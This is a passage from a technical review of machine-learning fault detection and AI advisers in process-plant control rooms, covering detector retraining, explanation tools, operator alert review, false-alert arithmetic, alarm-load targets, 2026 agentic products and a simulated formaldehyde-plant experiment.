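Farber and colleagues also tested ways to keep a detector running at reduced power. They imitated the change in the same kind of simulator by releasing a mass they had previously held still. The detectors could train on a year of data from before the change and varying amounts from after it. The score combined precision and recall over all thresholds. Guessing scored about 0.2, and about 0.8 was very good because each fault started too small to detect.

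When the relationships between signals were linear, a detector trained only on the new condition needed 1 to 2% of a year's data, roughly four to seven days, to reach 0.8. Two other methods needed only about nine hours of data. One gave rare conditions more weight in training. In one example, the new condition made up 1% of the data, and each of its samples counted on average 5.8 times as much as an ordinary one. The other method kept the full-power model and trained a second model on its residual errors.

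Nonlinear systems were much harder. Neural networks did little better than guessing until they had about five weeks of data from the new condition. With less data than that, simpler linear methods worked better. Beyond about five weeks, a linear model trained only on the new condition outperformed those that also used the old data. A separate model therefore seems a good remedy only once a plant has enough examples of the new condition.

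Yun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace-Driven Learning for Anomaly Detection in Process Transients*, improved on two earlier ways of reusing full-power data, but with synthetic data, so it is uncertain how these results would carry over to a plant. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, ran 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and a real sodium test facility. Detection rates were lower on the real equipment than in the simulator, and the size of the drop varied by detector.

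### Checking a diagnosis against plant history

Idaho has also worked with real plant data. *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used records from 2009 to 2020 from the Salem nuclear plant in the United States. Large pumps there draw river water to cool the steam condenser, and grass and debris often foul the system. Other faults were rare, and some occurred only once in that period.

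VIPER, the researchers' software, runs three classifiers and shows which signals influenced each one. They tested it on four past cases with known causes. All three classifiers were right about a healthy pump and one case of fouling. In the third case, two correctly diagnosed a fault in the pump's diffuser, while the other chose fouling. An engineer could check the diagnosis against the archive, where a bearing temperature of 33 to 42 °C indicated a diffuser fault. That evidence is fairly limited because the training data contained very few readings from such faults.

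In the fourth case, two of the three classifiers missed the fouling, so a majority vote gave the wrong answer. Yet all three had ranked the same signal, a temperature difference, as the most important. Agreement on the most important signal is therefore weak evidence that the diagnosis is right.

The results also differed by type of fault. An autoencoder trained only on healthy data detected fouling with moderate success but found no diffuser faults. A single detection rate for both would have depended mostly on how many fouling cases the test included. VIPER also displays the operating log beside the trends, because a planned pump stop can look like a failing pump.

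### What explanations did for operators at Boxberg

Dix and colleagues studied whether explanations help power plant operators with this kind of checking. In September 2023, they demonstrated the Boxberg dashboard to a group of operators at a training centre, then interviewed five of them individually for about 15 minutes each. The five included control-room and field operators, from trainees with a few months' experience to people who had worked there for 40 years. Each interviewee rated every part of the dashboard from 0 (not helpful at all) to 4 (absolutely helpful).

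All five gave the chart of signal contributions the highest rating because it would help them decide where to send a field operator. Most also gave top marks to a plot of the measured signal beside the trend the model predicted. In the existing control system, they had to look up limits and trends in separate places to make that comparison. The operators valued a list of related alarms because it saved them a search, though the researchers had doubted it would add anything, since operators can already see every alarm. Similar past events were useful mainly when someone had already found the cause.

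The feedback controls caused the most concern. Operators worried that a "chronic dissenter" might reject every alert and so hide real faults in future. They also expected colleagues to leave conflicting notes about the same event.

These ratings show what operators liked in a demonstration. The study did not measure whether the explanations made diagnoses faster or more accurate, or how often they misled anyone. They probably would mislead operators sometimes, because the "expected" trend is only the autoencoder's reconstruction, which may be wrong in a condition missing from the training data even when the measured signal is normal. A large contribution also shows where the model's error is, which may not be where the fault started. In the fouling example, the valve contributes most but is working correctly.

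*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a study of product inspection in factories, measured how often explanations misled people. Its 32 participants gave 582 responses to a model's judgements of product images. The researchers counted an explanation as misleading if a participant found it helpful but reached the wrong verdict on the model's answer. The rates for the three methods tested were 3.1%, 11.7% and 18.4% of responses. Participants rated one of the two worse methods as the most helpful by a small margin, so a plant should not choose explanations by ratings alone.

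A language model can also write a fluent, confident explanation that names the wrong cause. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* therefore leaves the diagnosis to conventional detectors and uses the language model only to put it into words. If the text breaks any of a set of rules, the software replaces it with a fixed template.

### Finding the same mistake across a dataset with HILAD

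A residual plot cannot show whether a model reached the right answer for the wrong reason. *A Reliable Framework for Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (Deng, Xuan and colleagues, 2024) shows a classifier that correctly labels a recording as anomalous but relies on a stretch where nothing was wrong. Such a model may fail when that harmless feature is absent. The paper's tool, HILAD, helps an expert find and correct these cases in groups.

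The software first highlights the moments that most influenced each classification. It then groups recordings that have similar shapes and similar highlights, using this distance between recordings *P* and *Q*:

*m* = α*d*(shape) + (1 − α)*d*(highlights)

Deng and colleagues set α to 0.5, so both parts have the same weight. The expert sees a summary of each group and marks the model's focus as correct or spurious. The software estimates a score for the unmarked groups from their marked neighbours. The expert can check these estimates and change the mark on any individual recording.

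For retraining, the software adds random noise to the moments that the model wrongly relied on, so the model can't use them as clues. Where the model focused on the right moments, the software adds noise to everything else. A wrong mark would therefore hide the real sign of a fault, and the software could spread the mistake to neighbouring groups.

Fifteen graduate students tested HILAD on data from a Mars rover and from a simulated system with a leaking valve that removes carbon dioxide from air. They first had to pass a test on recognising abnormal patterns, and they could retrain the model once per trial. Deng and colleagues compared the full tool with the original model, two automatic forms of retraining, and a version that let people mark only whole groups.

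On the rover data, the full tool had significantly better accuracy, precision, recall and F1 than every alternative. On the valve leaks, its accuracy, precision and F1 were significantly better, but its recall did not differ significantly from that of automatic retraining. The experts' corrections thus reduced false alerts, but there was no clear evidence that they helped the model catch more leaks. Marking individual recordings was worth the extra work, since the version limited to whole groups did worse on most measures. However, results with the full tool varied widely between participants.

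Deng and colleagues cut all 1,000 sequences in the rover test from two recordings, so many probably show the same few events. Every simulated leak was in the same valve. A plant trying HILAD would need to hold back whole events for testing, and preferably whole operating conditions, to find out whether a correction made at full load still helps during a start-up.

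## How operators review alerts

Once a corrected model is in service, the operators on shift have to judge each of its alerts while the process is running.

### From screen to decision

Suppose an operator receives an alert about a feed pump at 02:40. One of the pump's bearings is at 68 °C, but the detector predicted 61 °C from the pump's load and the air temperature. The alarm limit is 85 °C, so no alarm has sounded. The screen shows when the detector's score crossed its threshold, the measured and predicted trends, and the signals that contributed most to the score.

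Industry guidance separates such messages from alarms by urgency. The International Society of Automation's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) defines an alarm as requiring a timely response. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, describes an alert as drawing attention to changes that may need assessment or action "when time allows". A model can also raise an alarm rather than an alert. The international standard, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), covers model-based alarming and divides the operator's work into detecting, diagnosing and responding.

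To diagnose the pump alert, the operator compares the suspicious temperature with readings that do not depend on the same sensor:

| Check | Bearing is overheating | Sensor is faulty | Pump is working harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second sensor on the bearing | High | Normal | High |
| Vibration | Often higher | Unchanged | May change |
| Flow and motor current | Little change at first | Unchanged | Higher |
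| Field operator's handheld thermometer | High | Normal | High |

The dashboard's explanation is not an independent check on an alert, because it comes from the same model and readings. Rereading the original display isn't one either, because the display can be wrong. *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (Chemical Processing, 2021) describes a simulator test in which operators closed a valve and their screen showed it as closed, but it had stayed open. In such a case, the operator has to check the valve's effect on the process, such as whether the flow has stopped.

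The operator then chooses one of four outcomes:

| Decision | When it fits | Next step | Value as a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm | An independent reading supports a fault | Follow the procedure and call maintenance | Provisional event; an engineer sets the dates later |
| Reject | The operator has found a harmless cause | Record the cause | Provisional "normal" |
| Unsure | The evidence conflicts or time has run out | Set a time for a second look | None yet |
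| Pass on | Someone else is better placed to judge | Send it to a named person | None until that person answers |

An operator who rejects an alert needs to give a reason. "Load rose at 02:10" is a good reason, but "no alarm has sounded" is not, because the detector is meant to warn operators before the alarm sounds. The reason matters even more if the data scientist later uses the rejection to correct the model.

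Some alerts should never reach the operator. *When is an "alarm" not an alarm?*, by the safety consultancy exida, points out that messages meant for a maintenance technician or process engineer do not belong in the operator's alarm system. ISA's *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023) covers these messages. A plant could send an alert about slow fouling straight to the process engineer and keep the operator's screen for problems that may matter during the shift.

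The software can record part of the review automatically. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) used the logs of a simulated formaldehyde plant to track how quickly people reacted, which procedures and process displays they opened, and which alarms they acknowledged or silenced. Amazu and colleagues say that real plants store similar records of manual actions but rarely analyse them.

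Acknowledging an alert means only that somebody noticed it, so the software should not count an acknowledgement as confirming the alert. The operator needs to add the decision, the readings checked and the reason, because a log alone cannot show why the operator made the decision. The plant should store the eventual outcome in a separate field. If an engineer instead overwrites the operator's decision after a bearing fails, nobody can later work out what the operator could have known at the time.

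### Why most alerts can be false

A detector that rarely makes mistakes can still produce mostly false alerts. A year has 52,560 ten-minute windows. Suppose 20 of them contain an event, each lasting one window. A detector with 90% recall catches 18 of the events. If it also sends an alert in 1% of the 52,540 normal windows, it produces about 525 false alerts, so its precision is 18 out of 543, or about 3%.

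The general formula is:

precision = *rπ* / [*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)]

Here *r* is recall, *f* is the share of normal windows that raise a false alert, and *π* is the share of windows that contain an event, 0.038% in this case.

| Recall | False-alert rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 18 | 525 | 3% |
| 100% | 1% | 20 | 525 | 4% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 18 | 53 | 25% |
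| 90% | 0.034% | 18 | 18 | 50% |

Raising recall to 100% barely improves precision, the share of alerts that are correct. Cutting the false-alert rate by 90% raises precision about eightfold, but three in four alerts are still false.

When few alerts are real, checking a second sensor can help operators identify them. Suppose the second sensor supports 90% of the real events but only 5% of the false alerts. Of the 543 alerts, about 16 real ones and 26 false ones would pass this check, raising the chance that an alert is real from 3% to 38%. But an operator who rejected all the others would dismiss about two real events.

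### What false alerts do to attention

If five crews share the work equally, each sees about 109 of the 543 alerts in a year, and three or four of those (about one in 30) are real. If true and false alerts arrive in random order, the chance that the next 20 alerts are all false is about 51%. At 25% precision, it is about 0.3%. An operator at the first plant can therefore review alerts conscientiously for months and conclude from experience that they mean nothing.

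Laboratory experiments outside process plants suggest that people respond to fewer alarms when more of them are false. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, some of them false. For about nine in ten participants, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were true. If operators did the same at 3% precision and picked alerts at random, they would respond on average to fewer than one of the 18 real events in a year. Operators can see the trends, so they do not pick at random, but responding to so few alerts could still be dangerous.

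In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007), 32 students steered a cursor while an automated aid monitored a set of gauges for faults. When the aid often missed faults, the students relied on it less while it was silent. When it often gave false alarms, they relied on it less while it was silent and were also less willing to respond to its alarms, and their overall performance suffered more.

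Professionals may cope better with false warnings. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 collision warnings at American air traffic control centres in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, and about 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded late. They often saw the conflict coming and acted before the warning. A plant operator has fewer chances to do this, because a detector is most useful for faults that are hard to see on the screens. A precision of 3% is also far below the 55% in that study.

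The grinding-machine study by Reich and colleagues is closer to plant work, and its operators left most of a long burst of proposals unanswered.

Operators encounter missed events much less often than false alerts. If a detector misses two events a year and five crews share the shifts, an average operator is on shift for one miss every two and a half years, and may not recognise it as one. False alerts therefore probably shape an operator's opinion of a detector much more than misses do, even though a miss can cost the plant more.

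### How alerts add to the alarm load

Plants already have targets for the number of alarms an operator can handle. *Alarm Management By the Numbers* (VanCamp, 2016) summarises those in common use. VanCamp managed alarm products at Emerson, which makes control systems, and sat on the ISA committee that writes the American standard, ISA-18.2.

| Measure, per operator | Target | Level that calls for action |
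|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | Under 288 | Over 432 |
| Alarms per hour | Under 12 | Over 18 |
| Alarms per ten minutes | 1 to 2 | Over 3 |
| Share of ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms | Under 1% | Over 5% |

The target of 288 a day is the most an operator can manage, and is twice the limit of 144 given earlier. The action levels are examples, and each site would set its own.

These figures come from earlier editions of ISA-18.2, the EEMUA 191 guide and the international standard IEC 62682. A newer edition of ISA-18.2 came out in 2016, and ISA has begun a third revision. The second edition of IEC 62682 came out in December 2022, and IEC describes the technical changes as minor. The fourth edition of the EEMUA guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024), lists alerts as a separate "non-alarm" function. VanCamp notes that the targets are based largely on the practical experience of committee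 members' companies and that validating them requires more research on human performance.

By this measure, one detector is a small burden, since its 543 alerts a year come to about 1.5 a day. Fifty such detectors would produce 74 a day, a quarter of the 288 limit. But if each alert takes ten minutes to check, 74 alerts take more than 12 hours, or half the hours of a post staffed around the clock. With a false-alert rate of 0.1%, checking alerts from the same 50 detectors would take about an hour and a half a day. A plant should plan for the time that alerts take as well as their number.

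An average alarm rate can also be far below the rate in the worst hours. In one of VanCamp's examples, an operator received 16.5 alarms an hour on average, but 100.7 during alarm floods and 7.9 the rest of the time. False alerts probably cluster too, because an unfamiliar operating condition can last for hours and affect several detectors at once. IChemE gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of a flood, which ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. A plant could hold back non-urgent alerts until the flood ends.

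A few sources often produce most of the alarms. VanCamp describes a pattern in which ten sources, out of many thousands, produce about 80% of them. A monthly list of the detectors and signals with the most rejected alerts would show the data scientist where to start.

### Fewer alarms and more automation in an ethylene simulator

Reducing the number of messages does not necessarily improve the operator's results. Simonson, Keebler and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations*, using a realistic simulator of an ethylene plant and 11 qualified operators with between several months and 30 years of experience.

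Each scenario began with the failure of a refrigeration compressor. The operator had to isolate the plant by closing valves and stopping pumps while excess gas burned off in the flare. During this work, the faulty valve stayed open although the screen showed it as closed, and the operator had to find it. A different valve was faulty in each scenario.

The researchers varied two kinds of help. "Smart" alarms, which adapt to the state of the plant, reduced the number of alarms from about 250 to about five. A program that takes the plant to a safe holding state reduced the operator's control moves from about 120 to about eight. After each scenario, operators rated their workload on a standard questionnaire. The researchers also measured how much gas went to the flare between the first alarm and the moment the operator identified the faulty valve.

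The automation reduced both workload and flaring. The smart alarms reduced workload, but the plant flared about as much gas as before. (This comparison comes from Chemical Processing, whose account covers two alarm designs and four scenarios. The journal paper has a third, intermediate design and six scenarios.)

Removing 98% of the alarms made the work feel easier but did not clearly reduce the amount flared. The automation's advantage may come partly from the program isolating the plant faster than a person can, so it does not prove that operators found the valve because they had more time to think. The operators also knew in advance that the compressor would fail and that a valve would malfunction. Without that warning, on a real night shift, a flood of 250 alarms might do more harm.

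The study tested conventional alarms, not alerts from a machine-learning model. It is still a reason to be careful with supplier claims about the number of alarms, such as the one in Automation World's *Emerson Helps Romanian Refinery Cut DCS Alarm Volumes by More Than 95%* (2026). To find out whether operators now handle faults better, the refinery would have to measure how quickly and correctly they respond.

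### Why reviewed alerts make a detector look too good

Operators normally review only what the detector flags. In the example, they examine 543 alerts and confirm 18 events. Nobody examines the two missed events, so the records contain only the 18 events the detector caught, and recall appears to be 100%.

The error grows if the plant tunes the detector on these records. Suppose a data scientist raises the threshold, and the detector now catches 12 events instead of 18:

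| | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Events caught | 18 | 12 |
| Events missed | 2 | 8 |
| False alerts | 525 | 53 |
| Precision | 3% | 19% |
| Recall according to reviewed alerts | 100% | 100% |
| True recall | 90% | 60% |

Precision has improved sixfold, but the plant now misses four times as many events. The missed events don't appear in the records, so the fall in confirmed events from 18 to 12 might even look like a sign that the plant is healthier.

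Retraining can make this worse, because the next version of the model may learn to treat the missed events as normal operation. Trips, ordinary alarms and maintenance findings will reveal some of these events, but mostly the severe ones.

### Estimating missed events from silent periods

The remedy is to have an engineer review a random sample of periods in which the detector was silent. If there are *N* silent periods and the engineer finds *m* events in a sample of *n*, the estimated number of missed events is:

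*M* = *N* × *m*/*n*

The sample has to be random. If engineers choose periods that look interesting, they will find more events than an average period contains, and the estimate will be too high.

For one detector, the sample would have to be very large. The example has about 52,017 silent windows. If an engineer reviews 500 of them and finds no missed events, the estimate is zero. But if there are *M* missed events among *N* silent windows, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* windows is (1 − *n*/*N*)^*M*. Even with 310 missed events, that chance would be about 5%, so finding none in 500 windows is weak evidence that the detector misses little.

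The method becomes practical if an engineer reviews a whole day's trend at once and the plant combines results from similar equipment. Suppose 20 similar pumps each have a detector that catches 18 events a year, or 360 in total. An engineer reviews the periods without alerts on 52 randomly chosen days for each pump and finds six missed events across all 20. Scaled to a full year, that is 6 × 365/52, or about 42 missed events, so the estimated recall is 360 out of 402, or 90%. With only six missed events found, the 95% range for recall is about 80% to 96%. Reviewing the 1,040 days of data at five minutes each takes about 87 hours.

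The estimate of 42 assumes that the engineer recognises every event on a daily plot, which is unlikely for events that last ten minutes. The plant can test this by mixing in some days with known events without telling the engineer which they are. If the engineer finds only eight of ten known events, dividing the estimate by 0.8 corrects for the missed ones and raises it to about 53.

The plant can also sample more heavily from days when misses are likely, such as those when the score came close to the threshold. If the engineer reviews half of those days and a tenth of the others, each event found on a near-threshold day counts as two and each event found on another day counts as ten. Without these weights, the estimate would be wrong. Each missed event found also gives the data scientist a label that the alerts could not have supplied.

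### Products announced in 2026

Suppliers now offer systems that do part of the diagnosis and sometimes the response. In September 2026, the Texas company ControlRooms announced a system of four AI agents for chemical and energy plants. According to its press release on Chemical Online, *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, one agent detects unusual combinations of readings before conventional alarms sound. A second suggests remedies using plant documents and operating procedures, a third records operators' spoken or written observations, and a fourth drafts a summary for the next shift.

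ControlRooms claims that its technology is live at more than 30 plants, cuts through false positives and can deliver value within 28 days. The announcement doesn't report precision, the rate of missed events or a comparison of operators with and without the system. The company also claims that every alert and operator interaction makes the agents "smarter". This feedback has the gap described above, because an event that raises no alert leads to no interaction unless someone notices it independently.

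Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes a control-system platform that makes recommendations and can also act on the operator's behalf. Honeywell demonstrated it at a petrochemical site in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, run by Borouge International. Honeywell says the platform can reduce mistakes and downtime, let one operator take on more responsibilities, and help less experienced operators run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. The announcement calls the efficiency and reliability gains from the demonstration "potential". To support the claim about inexperienced operators, Honeywell would need to test them on faults with and without the system, including faults that the system diagnoses wrongly.

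Honeywell's chief executive, Vimal Kapur, has been more cautious about autonomy. In *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports Kapur's view that refineries and similar facilities run themselves "maybe 95%" of the time and that people can no longer keep up with the exceptions. In April, Kapur expected the industry to build systems that are "more augmented and less autonomous". Honeywell sells both the existing automation and the AI layer on top of it.

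An alert is harder to review when software acts on it before the operator has looked at it. Suppose an agent slows a feed pump because the bearing temperature is high, and the temperature falls. The operator can no longer tell from the trend whether the alert was right, because slowing the pump would cool the bearing whether the bearing was failing or the pump was just working hard on a warm night. To label the event, an engineer would need the readings from before the action, a record of exactly what the agent changed and, if possible, an inspection of the bearing.

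## What AI advice does to speed, workload and awareness in a simulated control room

Unlike a detector, an adviser names the fault and recommends what to do about it. The most detailed experiment on how such advice affects the person receiving it used a simulated formaldehyde plant, adapted by researchers in Italy, Ireland, Denmark and Austria. *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting dataset, which covers 92 people. Several papers analyse different parts of this dataset, so they are not independent replications, even where they agree.

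### The plant and its three faults

The simulated plant reacts methanol with air to make about 10,000 kg of formaldehyde solution an hour. It has six sections and 80 alarms, including irrelevant ones that the researchers added to distract the operator. The operator uses three screens: an overview, a close-up of one section, and a support screen with the alarm list, trends and any on-screen procedures or advice.

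Each participant faced three faults in the same order, in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes:

| Scenario | What fails | What the operator should do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automatic pressure control of the methanol tank | Set the nitrogen flow by hand | The tank implodes |
| 2 | Main nitrogen supply to the tank | Switch to the backup and slow the methanol pump while it starts | The tank implodes |
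| 3 | Cooling control in the heat recovery section | Call the supervisor and keep the reactor cool until a field operator has made the repair | The reactor overheats |

Nitrogen fills the space left as the pump draws methanol out of the tank. Without nitrogen, the pressure falls, air can enter and the tank may collapse. The third scenario is the hardest, because it sets off a flood of alarms and nobody can repair the fault from the control room.

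### How the adviser works

The adviser combines a *dynamic influence diagram* with reinforcement learning. The diagram builds on a Bayesian network, which links variables such as nitrogen flow and tank pressure by the probability of each value given the others. It adds the operator's possible actions and a measure of how bad each outcome would be. The diagram is dynamic because it repeats the network over ten one-minute steps to predict the state of the tank ten minutes ahead. Mietkiewicz and colleagues derived many of the probabilities from the physical equations of the process.

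To detect a fault, the software checks whether the readings fit together:

conflict = log [*P*(*e*₁) × *P*(*e*₂) × … / *P*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …)]

The top of the fraction is the probability of the readings if they were unrelated, and the bottom is the probability of seeing them together. A positive logarithm signals a conflict. Suppose the nitrogen valve is in automatic mode 90% of the time and the flow is low 10% of the time, but the two occur together only 1% of the time. The fraction is 0.09/0.01 = 9, so its logarithm is positive. The software next adds a possible fault, such as a failed control valve, to the readings. If the logarithm becomes negative, that fault explains the readings.

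The adviser then compares the expected utility of each action *a*:

*EU*(*a*) = Σ *U*(*a*, *h*) *P*(*h* | *e*)

Here *h* is a possible outcome, *U* is its value and *P* is its probability given the readings *e*. Mietkiewicz and colleagues put the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million. If an accident that expensive had a 20% chance of happening in automatic mode and a 1% chance under manual control, the expected losses would be $200,000 and $10,000, so the adviser would recommend manual control.

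The diagram works with ranges, so in the first scenario it recommends a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 m³ an hour. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning narrows this to one number, 5.6. The network learns by trial and error which settings keep the process close to its set points. The operator sees its number only if it lies within the diagram's range. This guards against a strange answer from the network, but not against a mistake in the diagram.

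The adviser's first answer was sometimes wrong. In the second scenario, it first diagnosed a fault in the control valve. When the flow was still low ten seconds later, it diagnosed a fault in the main supply and recommended the backup. In the third, it first recommended adjusting the cooling water by hand, which did not work, and then recommended calling the supervisor. But the researchers never planted lasting wrong advice, so the experiment cannot show how often people would make commission errors.

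The developers also built the adviser for the same faults they tested it on. They considered it infeasible to model the whole process and made a smaller model specifically for the third scenario. A real plant would also have faults that nobody had modelled.

### The comparison groups

The participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a few doctoral students and professors. Their average age was 25. According to Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, they watched a five-minute video and then trained for 30 to 45 minutes. The researchers divided them into four groups:

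| Group | Alarms | Written procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No priorities | On paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

Every group had written procedures, so the experiment does not show how people cope without any help.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compare 23 people without AI advice with 25 who had it, and describe the first group only as having no decision support. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, make the same comparison and specify that the group without AI advice had procedures on screen. The results therefore show what AI advice adds to on-screen procedures.

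### Faster reactions to the two simpler faults

Reaction time is how long a person took to switch the affected control from automatic to manual. Response time in the first two scenarios is how long they took to make the main correction. The table gives means in seconds for 21 people in each group. The *p* value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the advice had no effect:

| Scenario and measure | Screen procedures only | With AI advice | *p* |
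|---|---|---|---|
| 1, reaction | 276 | 107 | below 0.01 |
| 1, response | 339 | 259 | 0.07 |
| 2, reaction | 267 | 63 | below 0.01 |
| 2, response | 361 | 155 | below 0.01 |
| 3, reaction | 190 | 117 | 0.14 |
| 3, response | 788 | 680 | 0.08 |

People with advice reacted 169 seconds sooner in the first scenario and about 203 seconds sooner in the second. Part of this gain probably comes from an earlier warning. Amazu and colleagues, in their 2025 analysis of the simulator logs, measured reaction time from when the fault began, not from the first alarm. The adviser could display the cause before any alarm sounded, while the other group had to wait for the alarm or notice the trend. To separate the effect of the advice from that of the earlier warning, the researchers would need another group that received only the warning.

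The benefit also varied between people. In the first scenario, the standard deviation of reaction time was 131 seconds with advice and 46 without. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that several participants did not notice the advice immediately and many preferred the written procedures. Some turned to the advice only when they ran short of time. The averages therefore measure the effect of having advice available, which may differ from the effect of following it.

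A longer response time may be better in the last row of the table. In the log analysis, "response time" in the third scenario means how long the participant kept the reactor under control. If Mietkiewicz and colleagues used the same definition, the group with advice did slightly worse, though the difference was not significant.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues also report better "overall performance" with advice in the first two scenarios. But this is mostly another measure of speed, because they ranked people by how quickly they cleared the low-pressure alarm. The fastest quarter counts as "optimal" and the slower half as "poor", even if everyone in that half saved the tank.

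### Is the workload lower?

After each scenario, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. Its overall index combines six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration.

Frustration was the only workload measure that was significantly lower with advice (*p* = 0.02). For mental demand, effort and the overall index, *p* was 0.38, 0.85 and 0.59. These figures, from Mietkiewicz and colleagues' own table, do not support their conclusion that the adviser reduced workload. With six independent scales, there is about a 26% chance that at least one would give *p* < 0.05 by luck alone. Less frustration could still be a real benefit, even if the workload was the same.

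Their other evidence is a lower heart rate with advice, for which one test gave *p* = 0.05 and another 0.09. A later analysis by Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, weakens this evidence. It used data from 41 participants and adjusted pulse, skin temperature and pupil size for each person's baseline. Pulse was still lower with advice, but not significantly (*p* = 0.15). Neither skin temperature nor the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating and arousal, differed significantly.

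Pupil diameter did differ (*p* = 0.003), averaging about 3.3 mm with advice and 3.5 to 3.6 mm without. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, so this is the best evidence that advice lowered mental load, but it is weaker than the *p* value suggests. The analysis treated about 90 measurements from 41 people as independent, although most people contributed more than one. Pupils also respond to light, and the two groups looked at different parts of the screen. It is therefore still unclear whether AI advice reduces workload.

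### What happened to situation awareness

The researchers measured situation awareness in two ways. The first was the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a questionnaire that people complete after the task. It combines their ratings as follows:

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

*Demand* is how complex and changeable the situation seemed, and *supply* is how much attention the person could give it. A tool that makes a task seem simpler can raise the SART score even if understanding stays the same. People also cannot report what they did not notice. Mietkiewicz and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on any of the ten SART scales.

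In the second method, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), people answer questions while they work. Researchers scored the spoken answers from 1 to 5. The overall score was significantly lower with AI advice (*p* < 0.01).

This result is hard to interpret because the two groups did not get the same questions:

| Aspect | Question without advice | Question with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which alarm needs checking first, and why? | What is the AI system about? |
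| Understanding | Why is this alarm active, and what will you do? | What was the suggestion, and was it clear what to do and why? |
| Projection | What will change in the system now, and why? | The same question |

The timing of the questions also differed. Many participants heard them around the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes, but those with advice could hear the first as early as the 2nd minute, when they had seen less of the fault develop. The researchers who scored the answers had asked the questions themselves, so they knew which participants had advice.

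Even so, scores for the third question, which was worded the same for everyone, were significantly lower with advice, so the change of wording cannot explain the whole fall. Scores for the second question did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.14).

Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people relied too much on the AI adviser, while those who worked through the procedures took longer but came to understand the situation better. This is plausible, but people who fix a fault sooner also have less time to learn about it. Researchers could test this explanation by asking both groups the same questions at the same stage of the fault and having someone who doesn't know which group gave each answer score them.

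Abbas and colleagues state in their abstract that awareness increased, but their results and discussion report that it was lower with advice.

### What each kind of support changed

The log analysis covers 87 people and compares each group with the next, so it can separate the effects of alarm priorities, screen procedures and AI advice. These are the main significant differences:

| Change | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
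|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm priorities added | Fewer alarms | None | Fewer failures, but less accurate settings |
| Procedures moved from paper to screen | Faster response | Mixed performance | Fewer alarms acknowledged |
| AI advice added | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms and procedures opened | Faster reaction, response and recovery, fewer alarms, more accurate settings, milder consequences | More alarms acknowledged |

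AI advice did not significantly change the failure rate in any scenario. A failure meant that the plant shut down or the tank pressure did not recover in the first two scenarios, and that the reactor became much too hot in the third. Only colouring the alarms by priority significantly reduced failures, and only in the third scenario (*p* = 0.034).

That reduction may be a coincidence. Amazu and colleagues ran about 30 tests for each pair of groups, so one or two would give *p* values below 0.05 by chance even if the support made no difference. The evidence for faster reactions with AI advice is much stronger, because those *p* values round to zero.

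Participants also rated how helpful the procedures were. In the second scenario, the group with paper procedures and prioritised alarms gave them 4.57 out of 5, significantly higher than the 3.98 from the group with AI advice. The advice covered much the same steps as the screen procedures, and participants who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two contradicted each other. Some then stopped using the advice.

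### Trust and reliance

Abbas and colleagues looked for correlations among their many measures. People with more trust in the adviser reacted faster and had a lower pulse and skin conductance, which the researchers interpret as a sign of less stress.

These findings are best treated as ideas to test in another experiment. The researchers asked about trust only after all three scenarios, so a person may have trusted the adviser because the session went well. They reported correlations stronger than 0.4, but with about 25 people, a correlation of 0.4 barely reaches significance even when it is the only one tested. Comparing 40 measures would give 780 pairs, about 39 of which would reach significance by chance.

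Participants who followed the recommended numbers more closely recovered faster and had higher awareness scores. This seems to conflict with the lower awareness of the group as a whole, but two of the awareness questions were about the advice itself, so people who followed it closely would naturally answer them better.

Abbas and colleagues treated the recommended numbers as optimal and counted any departure from them as an error, so a participant with a good reason to choose a different setting would have scored worse. The measure therefore shows how closely people relied on the adviser, but not whether they were right to do so.

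### Predicting an operator's failure from the logs

Amazu and colleagues also investigated whether the behaviour recorded in the logs could predict a failed alarm response. One of their two methods is logistic regression:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …))

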